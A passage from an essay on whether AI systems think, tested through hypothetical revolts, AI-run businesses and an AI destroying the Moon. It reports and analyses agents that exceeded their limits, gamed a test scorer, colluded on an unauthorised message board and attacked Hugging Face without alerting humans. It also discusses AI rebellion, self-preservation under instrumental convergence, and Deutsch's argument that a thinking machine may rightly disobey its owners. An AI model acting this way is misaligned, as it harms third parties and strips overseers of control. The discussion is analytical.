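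Researchers have since tested newer models in games that involve real attempts. In *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026), models had to discover a hidden rule. GPT-5.2-Chat made nearly four or five guesses per game when it failed and fewer than two when it succeeded. It also showed more confirmation bias in failed games (50%) than in successful ones (20%), which suggests that the number of guesses reflects something about how well a model reasons. But *CausalGame* (2026), which tested 30 models, found that a model could survive well without understanding why its choices worked. Only about 0.3% of runs reached the best possible survival rate, and those runs scored zero for causal reasoning.

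People also fail many times in a row. *Quantifying dynamics of failure across science, startups, and security* (2019) reports that streaks of failure before a success are sometimes extremely long in all three fields, which shows that long streaks are normal for creatures that think. Its model predicts that the lengths of these streaks have a finite average and variance, so they wouldn't put people at the Limited level.

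Examiners also can't count failures they never see. Mendel may have discarded a dozen explanations in his head before he wrote one down, and a language model can do much the same in hidden reasoning. A system that has memorised the answer never fails, so examiners would still need the first clause of the criterion to exclude it.

### If people would have found it anyway

If effects are part of the test, examiners need a way to measure them, and the size of an effect depends on how soon people would have got the same result themselves. Suppose a system proves a theorem that saves $10 million worth of electricity a year. If people would have found the proof six months later, the system's effect is six months of savings, or $5 million. If they would have taken fifty years, the same proof's effect is $500 million.

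The result also depends on when people can use the theorem. If engineers won't have the necessary equipment for another three years, the six-month lead is worth nothing, while the fifty-year lead is still worth 47 years of savings, or $470 million.

Nobody can observe how long people would have taken to find the proof. Two mathematicians might agree that it would have been either six months or fifty years. If one gives fifty years a 10% chance, she expects an effect of about $55 million. If the other gives it a 50% chance, he expects about $250 million. Their estimates differ by a factor of nearly five, even if they agree about every line of the proof.

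Mendel's influence is hard to measure for the same reason. If de Vries and Correns would have worked out the laws of heredity in 1900 without his paper, even his posthumous effect was modest. Historians disagree about how much the two men had understood before they read the paper.

Measuring effects this way gives its strangest results when several systems work on one problem. If two systems independently prove the theorem on the same day, neither has any effect, since the other would have supplied the proof anyway. Yet together they may have saved people fifty years of waiting. Examiners could treat the two as a single system, but would then learn nothing about either one alone. As companies set more systems to work on the same open problems, each system will tend to have less effect, however well it thinks.

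### Turning $100,000 into $1 million

A threshold in dollars would at least be easy to check. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed one in his book *The Coming Wave*. In his "modern Turing test", according to Fortune's *The Turing test for measuring A.I. intelligence is outdated* (2023), an AI gets $100,000 and has to turn it into $1 million. To do this, the AI has to devise a product, plan an online business, find a manufacturer and list the product for sale. Suleyman wanted to measure "artificial capable intelligence", which The Decoder's *Deepmind founder proposes a new kind of Turing test* describes as an ability to perform complex tasks independently. He expected an AI to pass within two years.

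Passing Suleyman's test can't be necessary for thinking, because Mendel would probably have failed it, and Hackaday points out that most other people would too. Passing isn't sufficient either, at least without a time limit. Hackaday suggests that a simple script could pick mutual funds and wait, and at a return of 10% a year, $100,000 becomes $1 million in about 24 years. Suleyman did have a limit in mind, which Zhan and colleagues give as a few months.

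A time limit doesn't rule out luck. If a thousand programs each stake all their money on a fair bet at nine-to-one odds, about a hundred will pass. Examiners could demand three passes in a row, which only about one of the thousand would manage. But a reader quoted in Slashdot's *DeepMind Co-Founder Proposes a New Kind of Turing Test For Chatbots* argues that even a real business success might not be repeatable, because rivals would copy whatever worked.

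Starting capital matters as well. An AI that began with $100 million could make the same $900,000 from a return of 0.9%, which is less than many savings accounts pay. Requiring a tenfold gain instead of a fixed profit favours systems that start with very little money. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 finished the year with an average of $11,182 in a simulated competition between vending machines. The Decoder gives the starting balance in the original version of the simulation as $500. If the competition started from the same amount, the model multiplied its money by about 22. That is more than twice the ratio in Suleyman's test, but $11,182 is hardly a large effect. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* estimates that a strong human strategy could reach roughly $63,000 in a related version without the same competitors.

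The models in the competition also coordinated their prices, and GPT-5.6 Sol then undercut a minimum price it had suggested. A business can make money by fixing prices without creating new knowledge, so profit is poor evidence that a model has created any, even after accounting for luck and capital.

Andon Labs, the company that runs these simulations, has also had AI agents run real businesses. By August 2025, agents were running seven vending machines, with a little over $14,000 in total sales before costs, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026, the company opened a shop in San Francisco. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that it gave an agent called Luna $100,000 (the same starting sum as in Suleyman's test), a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit. Luna predicted that the shop would make a profit within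 three months.

Luna needed a lot of help to get access to the market. People signed the lease and dealt with some of the permits, and Andon Labs formally employs the staff, according to SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026). A prisoner without a bank account would need similar help, however clever she was. So an AI may fail only because it lacked access, or succeed partly because people gave it access.

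After five months, Luna had a little over $60,000 left. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) puts the shop's revenue at about $20,000, roughly what the company had to pay for the AI. Luna charged $48 for a book that normally costs $25. A human clerk said it was "almost like I'm running the store" while an AI had a checklist, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). An AI-run café in Stockholm was also struggling that November. Customers made fewer than ten purchases on most days, and on many of those days the AI cost at least as much to run as the café took in (Tuutti, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, 2026).

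Suleyman's two years ended in 2025, and none of these businesses has come near $1 million. They aren't a close match for his test, though, because he had online sales in mind and Andon Labs' founders never expected the shop to be lucrative. A dollar threshold also doesn't capture other things AI systems did that year, such as proving an open Erdős problem, since a proof may never earn any money.

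The shop's losses may partly reflect Luna's friendliness rather than the limits of the model's ability. Luna let 27 late arrivals by its staff pass without a warning, and etailment reports that Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, welcomes this friendliness even though more ruthless models made more money in tests.

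## An AI that leads a revolt

Luna had to deal with a few shop staff and some customers, but an AI that led a revolt would have to deal with thousands of people, some of them trying to stop it. Suppose a mining company uses an AI to draw up its shifts. Over several months the AI talks to the miners one by one. Then one morning 2,000 of them occupy the mine, send the managers home and start running it themselves, which they wouldn't have done without the AI.

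Leading the revolt looks like strong evidence that the AI thinks. It had to find out what different miners were angry about, since a young man on night shifts and a woman two years from her pension probably want different things. It had to persuade them to risk their jobs and to act on the same morning. It also had to adapt to its opponents. If the managers offered half the miners a pay rise to split them from the rest, the AI needed a response that day and couldn't look one up.

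The same occupation could come about in different ways. In an assigned revolt, somebody tells the AI to do it. For example, a union might ask it to organise an occupation and leave the details to it. This can satisfy all three clauses of the criterion, because none of them concerns where the aim came from. But if the union also supplied the plan, most of the credit belongs to the union.

In a scripted revolt, the AI follows a plan that already exists, such as a published handbook for strike organisers. This creates no new knowledge, so it fails the first clause of the test however many miners join, and anyone who has read the handbook can predict the AI's next step. The revolt may still have a large effect, but that is the only part of the test it can meet, as with the oxygen-producing bacteria.

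Examiners would struggle to rule out that a language model was following a script, because its training texts probably include hundreds of histories of revolutions and a century of fiction about machines that rise up, going back to Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* However, an organiser who learns from a handbook to find out what people are angry about still has to discover for herself that the night shift at a particular mine hates its foreman. So a revolt that succeeds purely by following a script is probably rare, even if much of what the AI adds is ordinary local knowledge.

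In a self-chosen revolt, the AI decides without prompting that the miners should run the mine, then works out how to bring that about. This can also satisfy all three clauses, and the AI's makers would find it even harder to foresee. Deutsch thinks that human thinking is mainly about choosing motivations, so he would presumably find this the most impressive kind of revolt, but it wouldn't count for more under the criterion. A self-chosen revolt would also be the hardest kind to establish, because examiners would have to show that the aim didn't come from the AI's instructions, its training or a miner's passing suggestion.

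### What the size of a revolt shows about its leader

The number of people who join a revolt is a poor measure of whoever started it. The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained why with a simple model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before he joins. Someone with little to lose has a low threshold, and someone who would never riot has one too high for any crowd to reach.

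Suppose 100 people in a square have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 then joins him, the two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window, but nobody is willing to join a single rioter, so the riot doesn't spread.

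Granovetter imagined newspapers describing two almost identical crowds differently, one as radicals and the other as solid citizens watching a lone troublemaker. He warned against inferring what individuals are like from what a group does, and the warning applies to leaders too. The window-breaker did the same thing both times, but by the definition of effect used here, his effect was 100 rioters in the first square and one in the second.

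Effects of this kind also don't sum to the size of the riot. In the crowd where everyone riots, removing the person with threshold 60 would stop the riot at 60 people, so her effect is 40 rioters. The same calculation for all 100 people gives a total of 100 + 99 + … + 1, or 5,050 rioters, although only 100 people rioted. Examiners therefore can't divide the credit for a revolt by asking what would have happened without each participant.

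Granovetter also gives a general equation. If $r(t)$ is the share of the crowd rioting at time $t$, and $F(x)$ is the share whose threshold is $x$ or lower, then

$$r(t+1) = F(r(t))$$

and the riot stops growing when $F(r) = r$. Suppose the thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25% of the crowd and a standard deviation of 12 percentage points. Solving the equation gives a riot of about 4% of the crowd. If the average falls to 24%, everyone riots.

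So a barely competent leader who lowered each person's threshold by one percentage point could turn a scuffle into a total revolt. A brilliant one who lowered thresholds in a more cautious crowd from an average of 50% to 40% would persuade almost nobody to join. An observer who didn't know the thresholds couldn't predict either result, but that unpredictability comes from the crowd, not from how well the leader thinks.

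Real crowds may be less sensitive to small differences in thresholds. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in individual behaviour reduces this sensitivity and so makes the group more predictable. In the square with the lone rioter, two people have a threshold of 2. If either of them joins on a whim, there are two rioters and the rest of the crowd follows. If each has a 5% chance of joining every hour, there is about a 91% chance that at least one does within a day. A leader who persuaded one of them to join would then probably have brought the riot forward by only a few hours.

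A leader's knowledge is better evidence of thinking than the number of people who follow. Any second rioter would have set off that crowd, so the sensible plan was to find the two people closest to joining and persuade one of them. An AI that worked this out by talking to the crowd would have created useful knowledge, although one that pestered people at random might have got the same 100 rioters.

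Some revolts don't require persuasion. Two workers might each be willing to strike if the other did, but if neither knows this about the other, both keep working. Someone can start a strike just by putting them in the same room.

### Disobedience as a mark of thinking

Deutsch would see disobedience as the important part of a revolt. In his 2019 essay, he contrasts TOM, the "Totally Obedient Moron" of introductory books about computers, with DATA, a "Disobedient Autonomous Thinking Application". He thinks a program that could never question the aim of obeying its owners would be unable to have some ideas.

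He compares building a machine that can't help playing chess to raising a child to be unable to choose his own path. Such a person, he writes, would be "morally entitled to rebel", and sooner or later some would. Deutsch and Siskin's *Knowledge Creation and its Risks* summarises a talk in which he called attempts to shackle such a machine's thinking slavery. He doesn't expect thinking machines to be violent by nature. He holds that members of an open society aren't inherently violent, and that people can avoid a robot uprising by giving these machines full rights.

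On this view, an AI thinks if it is able to disobey, so one that has always obeyed may still think. A revolt would be evidence of this ability only if the AI really disobeyed. A jammed printer doesn't do what its owner wants, but it isn't disobeying. A chatbot that refuses to help with a burglary disobeys its user, but it is doing what its developers trained it to do. The mining company's AI disobeyed in the relevant sense only if it understood what the company wanted and rejected it for its own reasons.

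Deutsch thinks a test for disobedience would be paradoxical. He imagines a school with compulsory disobedience lessons and an exam, where a pupil presumably earns extra credit for not turning up. Examiners could avoid part of the paradox by keeping the test secret. They could give an AI orders that a thinking being would have good reason to refuse, and see whether it refused. But they would have to exclude refusals that its developers had trained into it, and a thinking being might still obey out of fear or politeness.

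He also says that nobody can prove from a thinking program's starting state, without running it, that it will never think a particular thought. This can't serve as a test either, because plenty of dull programs are just as hard to reason about. Turing proved in 1936 that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop.

### Rebellion as a means to almost any goal

An AI might also rebel for a less flattering reason. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would tend to seek the same few things, such as staying switched on, keeping their goals unchanged and acquiring resources. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea, now known as instrumental convergence, that some subgoals are useful for almost any final goal.

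Suppose an AI's only goal is to complete a catalogue of beetles, which will take five years, and each year there is a 20% chance that its owners will switch it off. If it obeys, its chance of finishing is $0.8^5$, or about 33%. If a revolt has a 50% chance of succeeding and leaving it free to work, rebelling raises its chance of finishing to 50%. It therefore rebels, and the calculation doesn't depend on what it is cataloguing.

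Rebelling doesn't always improve the AI's chances of reaching its goal. If the catalogue took only one year, the AI would have an 80% chance of finishing it without rebelling. And an AI whose goal included respecting its owners' wishes might not rebel whatever the odds. Still, many goals can give an AI a reason to rebel, which casts doubt on the idea that rebellion proves an AI has thought about its goals and chosen them.

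An AI that had reflected on its servitude and found it unjust might lead the miners into the pit offices. The beetle cataloguer might do the same if it needed the mine's computers, and the two revolts could look identical. They might differ later, if the owners credibly promised the AI five years of uninterrupted work. The cataloguer would then have no reason to keep fighting, but the other AI might still want its freedom.

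None of this shows that the cataloguer doesn't think. Planning a revolt takes a lot of thought whatever the purpose, and people who riot over the price of bread can think even though they didn't choose to need food. A revolt for the sake of beetles can meet the criterion as easily as a revolt for liberty.

Deutsch could reply that the cataloguer would probably lose. He argues that restricting a mind's creativity to a single purpose makes it worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties, and he dismisses Bostrom's example of an AI that turns the planet into paper clips on these grounds. A revolt involves many unforeseen difficulties, so if he is right, a successful revolt would be decent evidence of a mind that is free to change its aims.

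### How persuasive AI systems are

No AI is known to have led a human revolt, but researchers have measured how well AI models persuade people, which is one of the abilities a leader would need. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments comparing AI models with several groups of human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The team, mainly from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, released the paper as a preprint in June.

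In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigned them to a text conversation with either an AI or a human who argued for the proposal, without telling them which. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and afterwards participants rated the proposal again. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

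| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Shift they achieved (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Returning debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters were well placed to succeed. They included four world champions, chose the proposals themselves, and the best of them could win £1,000. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations, but improved their results by only one point, which could easily be chance. Of the people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups.

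The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from writing faster and writing more. It wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also cut its checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. False claims seem to have worked about as well as true ones, which is a problem for using persuasion as evidence of knowledge.

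The results also cast some doubt on the idea that a leader has to understand people's grievances. In most of the human conversations, persuaders said they had relied more on stories, their partner's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the others. But a quarter of an hour with a stranger may be too short for sympathy to make a difference, and a friend at the mine would have years to win people over.

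In the fourth experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months. An AI leading a revolt would therefore have to act before its influence faded or keep persuading people.

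Giving away part of a £1 bonus is also a much smaller sacrifice than risking a job or a prison sentence, and the participants had volunteered for the conversation. In Granovetter's model a small push can sometimes be enough, but nobody knows how many points of agreement with a policy correspond to one point on a riot threshold. The researchers also gave the AI its aim and its strategy of supplying a lot of information, so the experiments tested at most part of a revolt that people had assigned to it.

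### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents have already organised themselves against their operators' rules without anyone telling them to. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills using agents that were each supposed to work alone. According to METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI systems, about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate on a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

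Many of the agents had impossible tasks, so they looked for another way to get a passing score. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an early account on the blog Astral Codex Ten, suggested that the AI was looking for an answer key. METR's investigators read some of the agents' recorded reasoning and concluded instead that most of the attackers wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. These agents already had a way to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had got them, although OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

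METR had an AI label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour. An agent could have several:

- 97 wanted access to the scorer or information about it
- 66 wanted shared resources or credentials
- 25 had an assignment from another agent
- 21 wanted to help their peers or the group

METR didn't have time to check these labels closely. It also warns that its three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and did not see a small fraction of the agents' activity.

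It is hard to identify a leader. One agent, while active, sent roughly 10% of the assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly sampled agents had taken on work that traced back to that agent. But other agents coordinated the attack itself, and three-quarters of the agents in the peak hour apparently joined without an assignment.

Participation rose from about 20% of the agents on the board to over 90% after one agent showed that an attack could work. This resembles one of Granovetter's cascades. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but carried on, noting that its task was impossible and its "peers" were "doing it". Copies of the same model may have very similar thresholds. If every agent had a threshold of 20%, no more would join at 19% participation, but everyone would join at 20%. The pattern doesn't prove that the agents were following each other, since they may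 all have been responding to the news that an attack could work.

Instrumental convergence explains part of what the agents did. A test score has no obvious connection with another company's computers, but the agents collected resources and credentials that would be useful for many purposes. Instrumental convergence doesn't easily explain why some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, because an agent that cared only about its own score would have let another agent take the risk.

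The attack also bears on disobedience. Agents often recognised that the attack was out of bounds, but ethical doubts rarely stopped them, and METR found no agent that alerted a human. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. That refusal is at least as interesting as the others' rule-breaking, because it went against what the other agents were doing. The refusal may also have been what OpenAI trained the model to do.

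### Whether the incident satisfies the criterion

The agents probably created new knowledge. *The Hugging Face Incident* describes the attack as using a novel flaw, so the agents had found something true and useful to them that the system's defenders hadn't known. METR also thinks the group reached several results that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

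Some of their other inventions were less original. Two agents separately thought of setting up a mailbox for replies, and others copied it. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began to sign their messages cryptographically. People invented mailboxes and digital signatures long ago, and both were surely in the models' training data. The agents deserve credit for noticing that these would help, but not for inventing them.

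The incident could have been foreseen in broad terms. Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that readers would have dismissed a fictional version as "too on the nose", because it fitted old warnings about AI so neatly. METR notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, so OpenAI could reasonably have expected them to do it again. But the second clause is about the means, and there is no sign that OpenAI or outside experts foresaw which flaws the agents would find or how they would divide up the work.

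The agents also spent days trying to get past a check that didn't exist, when they could have passed by submitting the answers they already had. People waste years on false assumptions too, so this isn't evidence that the agents weren't thinking. But it does mean they accomplished little, and by the end of the period METR studied, they still hadn't found a general way to fool the scorer.

Even so, they had kept finding ways around obstacles while pursuing an extremely narrow goal. That counts against Deutsch's claim that narrow minds cope badly with unforeseen difficulties, though he could point out that none of these agents questioned their situation enough to discover that the main obstacle was imaginary.

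Judged by the standard of a gifted individual, the incident fails the third clause. The agents reached private databases and code, which was serious for Hugging Face, but much smaller groups of human hackers have done comparable damage. The larger effects probably came from the public reaction. Platformer describes a debate about whether lawmakers should push for ways to control the pace of AI development. If that debate leads to new laws, those laws will be a response to what the agents did, not a result of the knowledge the agents created.

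This standard may be unfair to a group that ran for less than a week, and the agents might have produced more in a week of undisturbed work, but the third clause is about what they actually did. The criterion is only a sufficient condition, so the agents may have been thinking even though they failed it. Their recorded reasoning about obstacles, risks and one another is much better evidence on that question than the fact that 700 of them joined in.

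The incident was also only partly a revolt. OpenAI had given the agents the original aim of getting a good score, and the agents chose means that nobody had authorised. They rarely reasoned about how to keep people from detecting them, and METR describes no grievance against OpenAI.

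## An AI that chooses to destroy the Moon

The agents that attacked Hugging Face fell short of the third clause because they changed so little. Suppose instead that an AI decides to destroy the Moon without anyone telling it to, works out how, and succeeds. The effects would be large enough, because the Moon causes most of the tides, and enough of its rubble falling to Earth could heat the atmosphere until hardly anything survived.

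### How much energy it would take

To destroy the Moon for good, the AI has to throw the pieces apart so fast that gravity never pulls them back together. The least energy that can do this is called the gravitational binding energy. To calculate it, imagine peeling the Moon like an onion and carrying each thin layer infinitely far away. When a ball of mass $m$ and radius $r$ is left, removing its outer layer, of mass $dm$, takes an energy of $Gm\,dm/r$, where $G$ is the gravitational constant. If the Moon has mass $M$, radius $R$ and the same density throughout, then $m = M(r/R)^3$, and adding up all the layers gives

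$$E = \int \frac{Gm}{r}\,dm = \frac{3GM^2}{R^6}\int_0^R r^4\,dr = \frac{3GM^2}{5R}$$

The Moon's mass is $7.35 \times 10^{22}$ kilograms and its radius is 1,737 kilometres, so

$$E \approx \frac{3 \times (6.67 \times 10^{-11}) \times (7.35 \times 10^{22})^2}{5 \times (1.737 \times 10^{6})} \approx 1.2 \times 10^{29} \text{ joules}$$

The assumption of even density does little harm. The Moon is slightly denser towards its centre, which makes the true figure a little higher.

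Dispersing the Moon would take the Sun's whole output, about $3.8 \times 10^{26}$ joules per second, for about five and a half minutes. People use roughly $6 \times 10^{20}$ joules a year, and at that rate they would need about 200 million years to use the same amount of energy. Nearly 600 billion bombs as powerful as the largest ever tested would release that much energy, while the world has about 12,000 nuclear warheads, nearly all of them much less powerful. The equivalent amount of TNT would weigh 40% as much as the Moon.

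If "destroy" only means breaking the Moon up, another method would take less energy. The Moon orbits at about 1 kilometre per second. If something slowed it to 0.3 kilometres per second, it would fall to within about 18,000 kilometres of the Earth, where the Earth's gravity would begin to pull it apart. Slowing it that much would remove about $3.5 \times 10^{28}$ joules of kinetic energy, a little over a quarter of the first figure. Astronomers understand the principle well, but nobody knows how to slow something that size.

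The AI would need new knowledge, not just more bombs, because nobody knows how to build an industry that could make 600 billion of them and bury them throughout the Moon. A more promising plan might use machines that copy themselves and build solar collectors in space. Collectors that caught a millionth of the Sun's light, about 2,200 times as much as reaches the Earth, would gather enough energy in about ten years. Known physics seems to allow this, so the AI might not have to discover any new laws of nature. It would still have to create new knowledge to solve a great many engineering problems that no one has solved.

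### A collision, a button and an invention

A collision that involved no thinking could also destroy the Moon. A body with two-thirds of the mass of Ceres, the largest asteroid, would have enough energy if it hit at 20 kilometres per second and all of that energy went into breaking the Moon apart. The impact that made the Moon's largest known crater had about 1/300 of the energy needed. If the body came from outside the solar system, astronomers might not detect it until late. The effect would be as large as the AI's, but like the oxygen from cyanobacteria, it would not be evidence of thought.

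Suppose that engineers have already built a device that can destroy the Moon, and an AI presses the button. If nobody else would have pressed it, the AI's effect is the loss of the Moon. Its makers may also not have predicted this. But the AI has created no knowledge, and a cat walking across the control panel could have pressed the same button.

The engineers, however, did create the knowledge that led to the Moon's destruction. The criterion is about creating knowledge, regardless of who chooses to use it. The engineers could therefore meet the criterion even if they had built the device to deflect asteroids and were horrified by what happened. So could an AI that invents such a device but leaves someone else to decide whether to use it.

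An AI that invents its own means of destroying the Moon satisfies all three clauses. Its makers might predict that it will destroy the Moon, if they know its goals and abilities, but they can't foresee the method. Many cases would fall between inventing the means and pressing a button. An AI that only followed a complete design from its training texts would do no better on the test than the one that ran a revolt from a handbook.

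### Able but unwilling

An AI might be able to destroy the Moon but have no disposition to do so, just as people never do almost all of the things they could do. In 1958, for example, the US Air Force asked physicists to study setting off a nuclear bomb on the Moon as a show of strength. Leonard Reiffel, who led the study, later said that it would have been feasible, but the Air Force dropped the idea, and the public learned of it only about 40 years later. Until then, people couldn't tell by looking at the Moon whether the United States was unable to bomb it or had decided not to.

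*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) considers why an AI with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped, and any of its reasons could apply to a machine for destroying moons. The AI might have no use for the technology, or developing it might take too many resources. The AI's values might forbid it, or the AI might have made a binding commitment not to develop it. It might also worry about what the technology would do if the AI ever lost control.

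Bostrom also gives a reason to expect the opposite. With good enough technology, an AI could turn matter into computers, defences or almost anything else it needed, and its projects could easily use up more than one planet. This is another case of instrumental convergence, and it means an AI might take the Moon apart without caring about the Moon. It would probably start elsewhere, since a kilogram needs about 20 times as much energy to escape the Moon's gravity as to escape that of Ceres. But the whole asteroid belt has only about 3% of the Moon's mass, so an AI that wanted enough material would eventually use the Moon too.

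### Can any intelligence have any goal?

Whether a very intelligent AI would want the Moon gone depends partly on how intelligence and goals are related. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis holds that nearly any level of intelligence could in principle go with nearly any final goal, meaning a goal that a system pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. An AI could be superb at all of this and have counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay as its only final goal.

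The thesis has a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid wouldn't stay intelligent for long. Bostrom also claims only that the combinations are logically possible, not that it would be easy to build an AI with whatever goal one likes.

Bostrom draws some support for the thesis from the philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without a desire. If an AI believes that destroying the Moon would kill everyone on Earth, this belief will stop it only if it cares about people or something else that depends on them. Bostrom thinks the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong. For example, an AI might have desires strong enough to override any motivation its beliefs produce, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming the beliefs that are supposed to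 motivate it.

None of this establishes how likely an AI is to want the Moon destroyed. *a tale of 2 5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes the claim that almost all combinations of intelligence and motivation are possible from the claim that they are all about equally likely. The first claim is much easier to defend. For example, a chess grandmaster could want to lose every game, but this is very unlikely.

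#### Would a wiser AI know better?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks about them. If they are correct, a sufficiently intelligent AI might discover that destroying the Moon is wrong and leave it alone.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) points out in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that moral realism isn't enough for this by itself. Any sufficiently intelligent AI must also be able to learn what morality requires, and learning it must compel the AI to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it, though he doesn't rule it out.

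The philosopher Leonard Dung thinks the argument fails at the last requirement. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists on the nature of morality accepted or leaned towards realism. Only 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that people who sincerely judge that they ought to do something have a reason or motive to do it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks realists are especially likely to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

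Even if internalism is true, it might not stop an AI from destroying the Moon. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could explain perfectly well why cruelty is wrong and not care at all. They only deny that she sincerely judges cruelty to be wrong. Similarly, an AI could write an excellent essay against destroying the Moon and destroy it the next day, and an internalist would conclude that the AI hadn't meant what it wrote.

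A moral AI might also choose to destroy the Moon. If pleasure is the only thing that matters, Häggström notes, a perfectly moral AI would have strong reasons to convert as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. The Moon would be a candidate because it contains a lot of matter and, as far as anyone knows, nothing that feels pleasure. Bostrom has suggested a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for people and animals, which would presumably protect the Moon.

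#### Can understanding leave goals alone?

Another objection is that understanding and goals can't be separated in this way. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the separation for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. They doubt that it holds for general intelligence, which includes everything people's minds can do. People can ask whether a goal is worth having and give it up. Someone raised to count sand could decide that she had better things to do with her life, and an AI that surpassed people at everything should be able to do the same.

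Häggström replies that an AI reviewing its goals needs a standard to judge them by, and that standard is its current goal. Suppose an AI that wants to destroy the Moon asks whether it would be better to want something else. By its own standard, "better" means more likely to end with the Moon destroyed. Wanting something else would usually make that less likely, so it keeps the goal it has. Häggström suggests that people change their goals more readily because they don't know very clearly what they want.

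He does allow exceptions. In one of his examples, an AI that wants only paperclips meets a much more powerful AI that can read its code. The stronger AI orders it to start caring about ecosystems. If the paperclip AI obeys, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips, and if it refuses, the stronger AI will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. Obeying leads to more paperclips, so the paperclip AI gives up its goal.

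*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020), by James Miller, Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström, uses cases of this kind to argue against a strong version of the thesis, which holds that nearly any goal can be combined with nearly any level of intelligence in every environment. The cases don't count against a weaker version, which requires only that the two can be combined in some environment.

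Müller and Cannon's best evidence is that people change their goals after thinking about them. Häggström explains why an AI with a perfectly clear and fixed final goal wouldn't, but he doesn't show that a highly intelligent AI would have such a goal. He admits that this makes part of his argument circular.

Current training methods give the thesis some support. Dung points out that developers can train a system to do very well on almost any reward, even a silly one. Some game-playing programs have learned to move in circles forever because that earned points. He leaves open whether training on just any reward could teach an AI to solve a wide range of real-world problems.

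Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that an AI could do this. An AI with only one goal would face the frame problem, because any plan in the real world has far more possible consequences than anyone could check. Heylighen's examples of what might disrupt a paperclip factory include rust, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, and each remedy can cause new trouble. Animals cope because evolution has given them many separate preferences that rule out most options in advance. For example, an animal that dislikes bitter tastes can spit out a berry without working out whether it is poisonous.

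Heylighen thinks language models cope in a similar way, since they absorb human values along with knowledge. He argues that a model looking for better ways to make paperclips would never suggest making them out of people, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step.

Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent system needs some way to ignore most possibilities, but that doesn't mean it needs values that would protect the Moon. AlphaGo learned to ignore nearly all legal moves while pursuing only a win. Go is much simpler than the real world, though, and Heylighen accepts that computers do well on well-defined problems. The Hugging Face attack is harder to reconcile with his view, because the agents had learned from human text and were dealing with another company's real computers, and they often went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was out of bounds.

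### What an untouched Moon proves

This dispute makes little difference to the criterion, because on either view the Moon's survival is very weak evidence about what an AI can do. If intelligence leads to goodness, and goodness means leaving the Moon alone, every AI that could destroy the Moon will refrain. If Bostrom is right, some capable AIs might destroy it, but many others would have no reason to.

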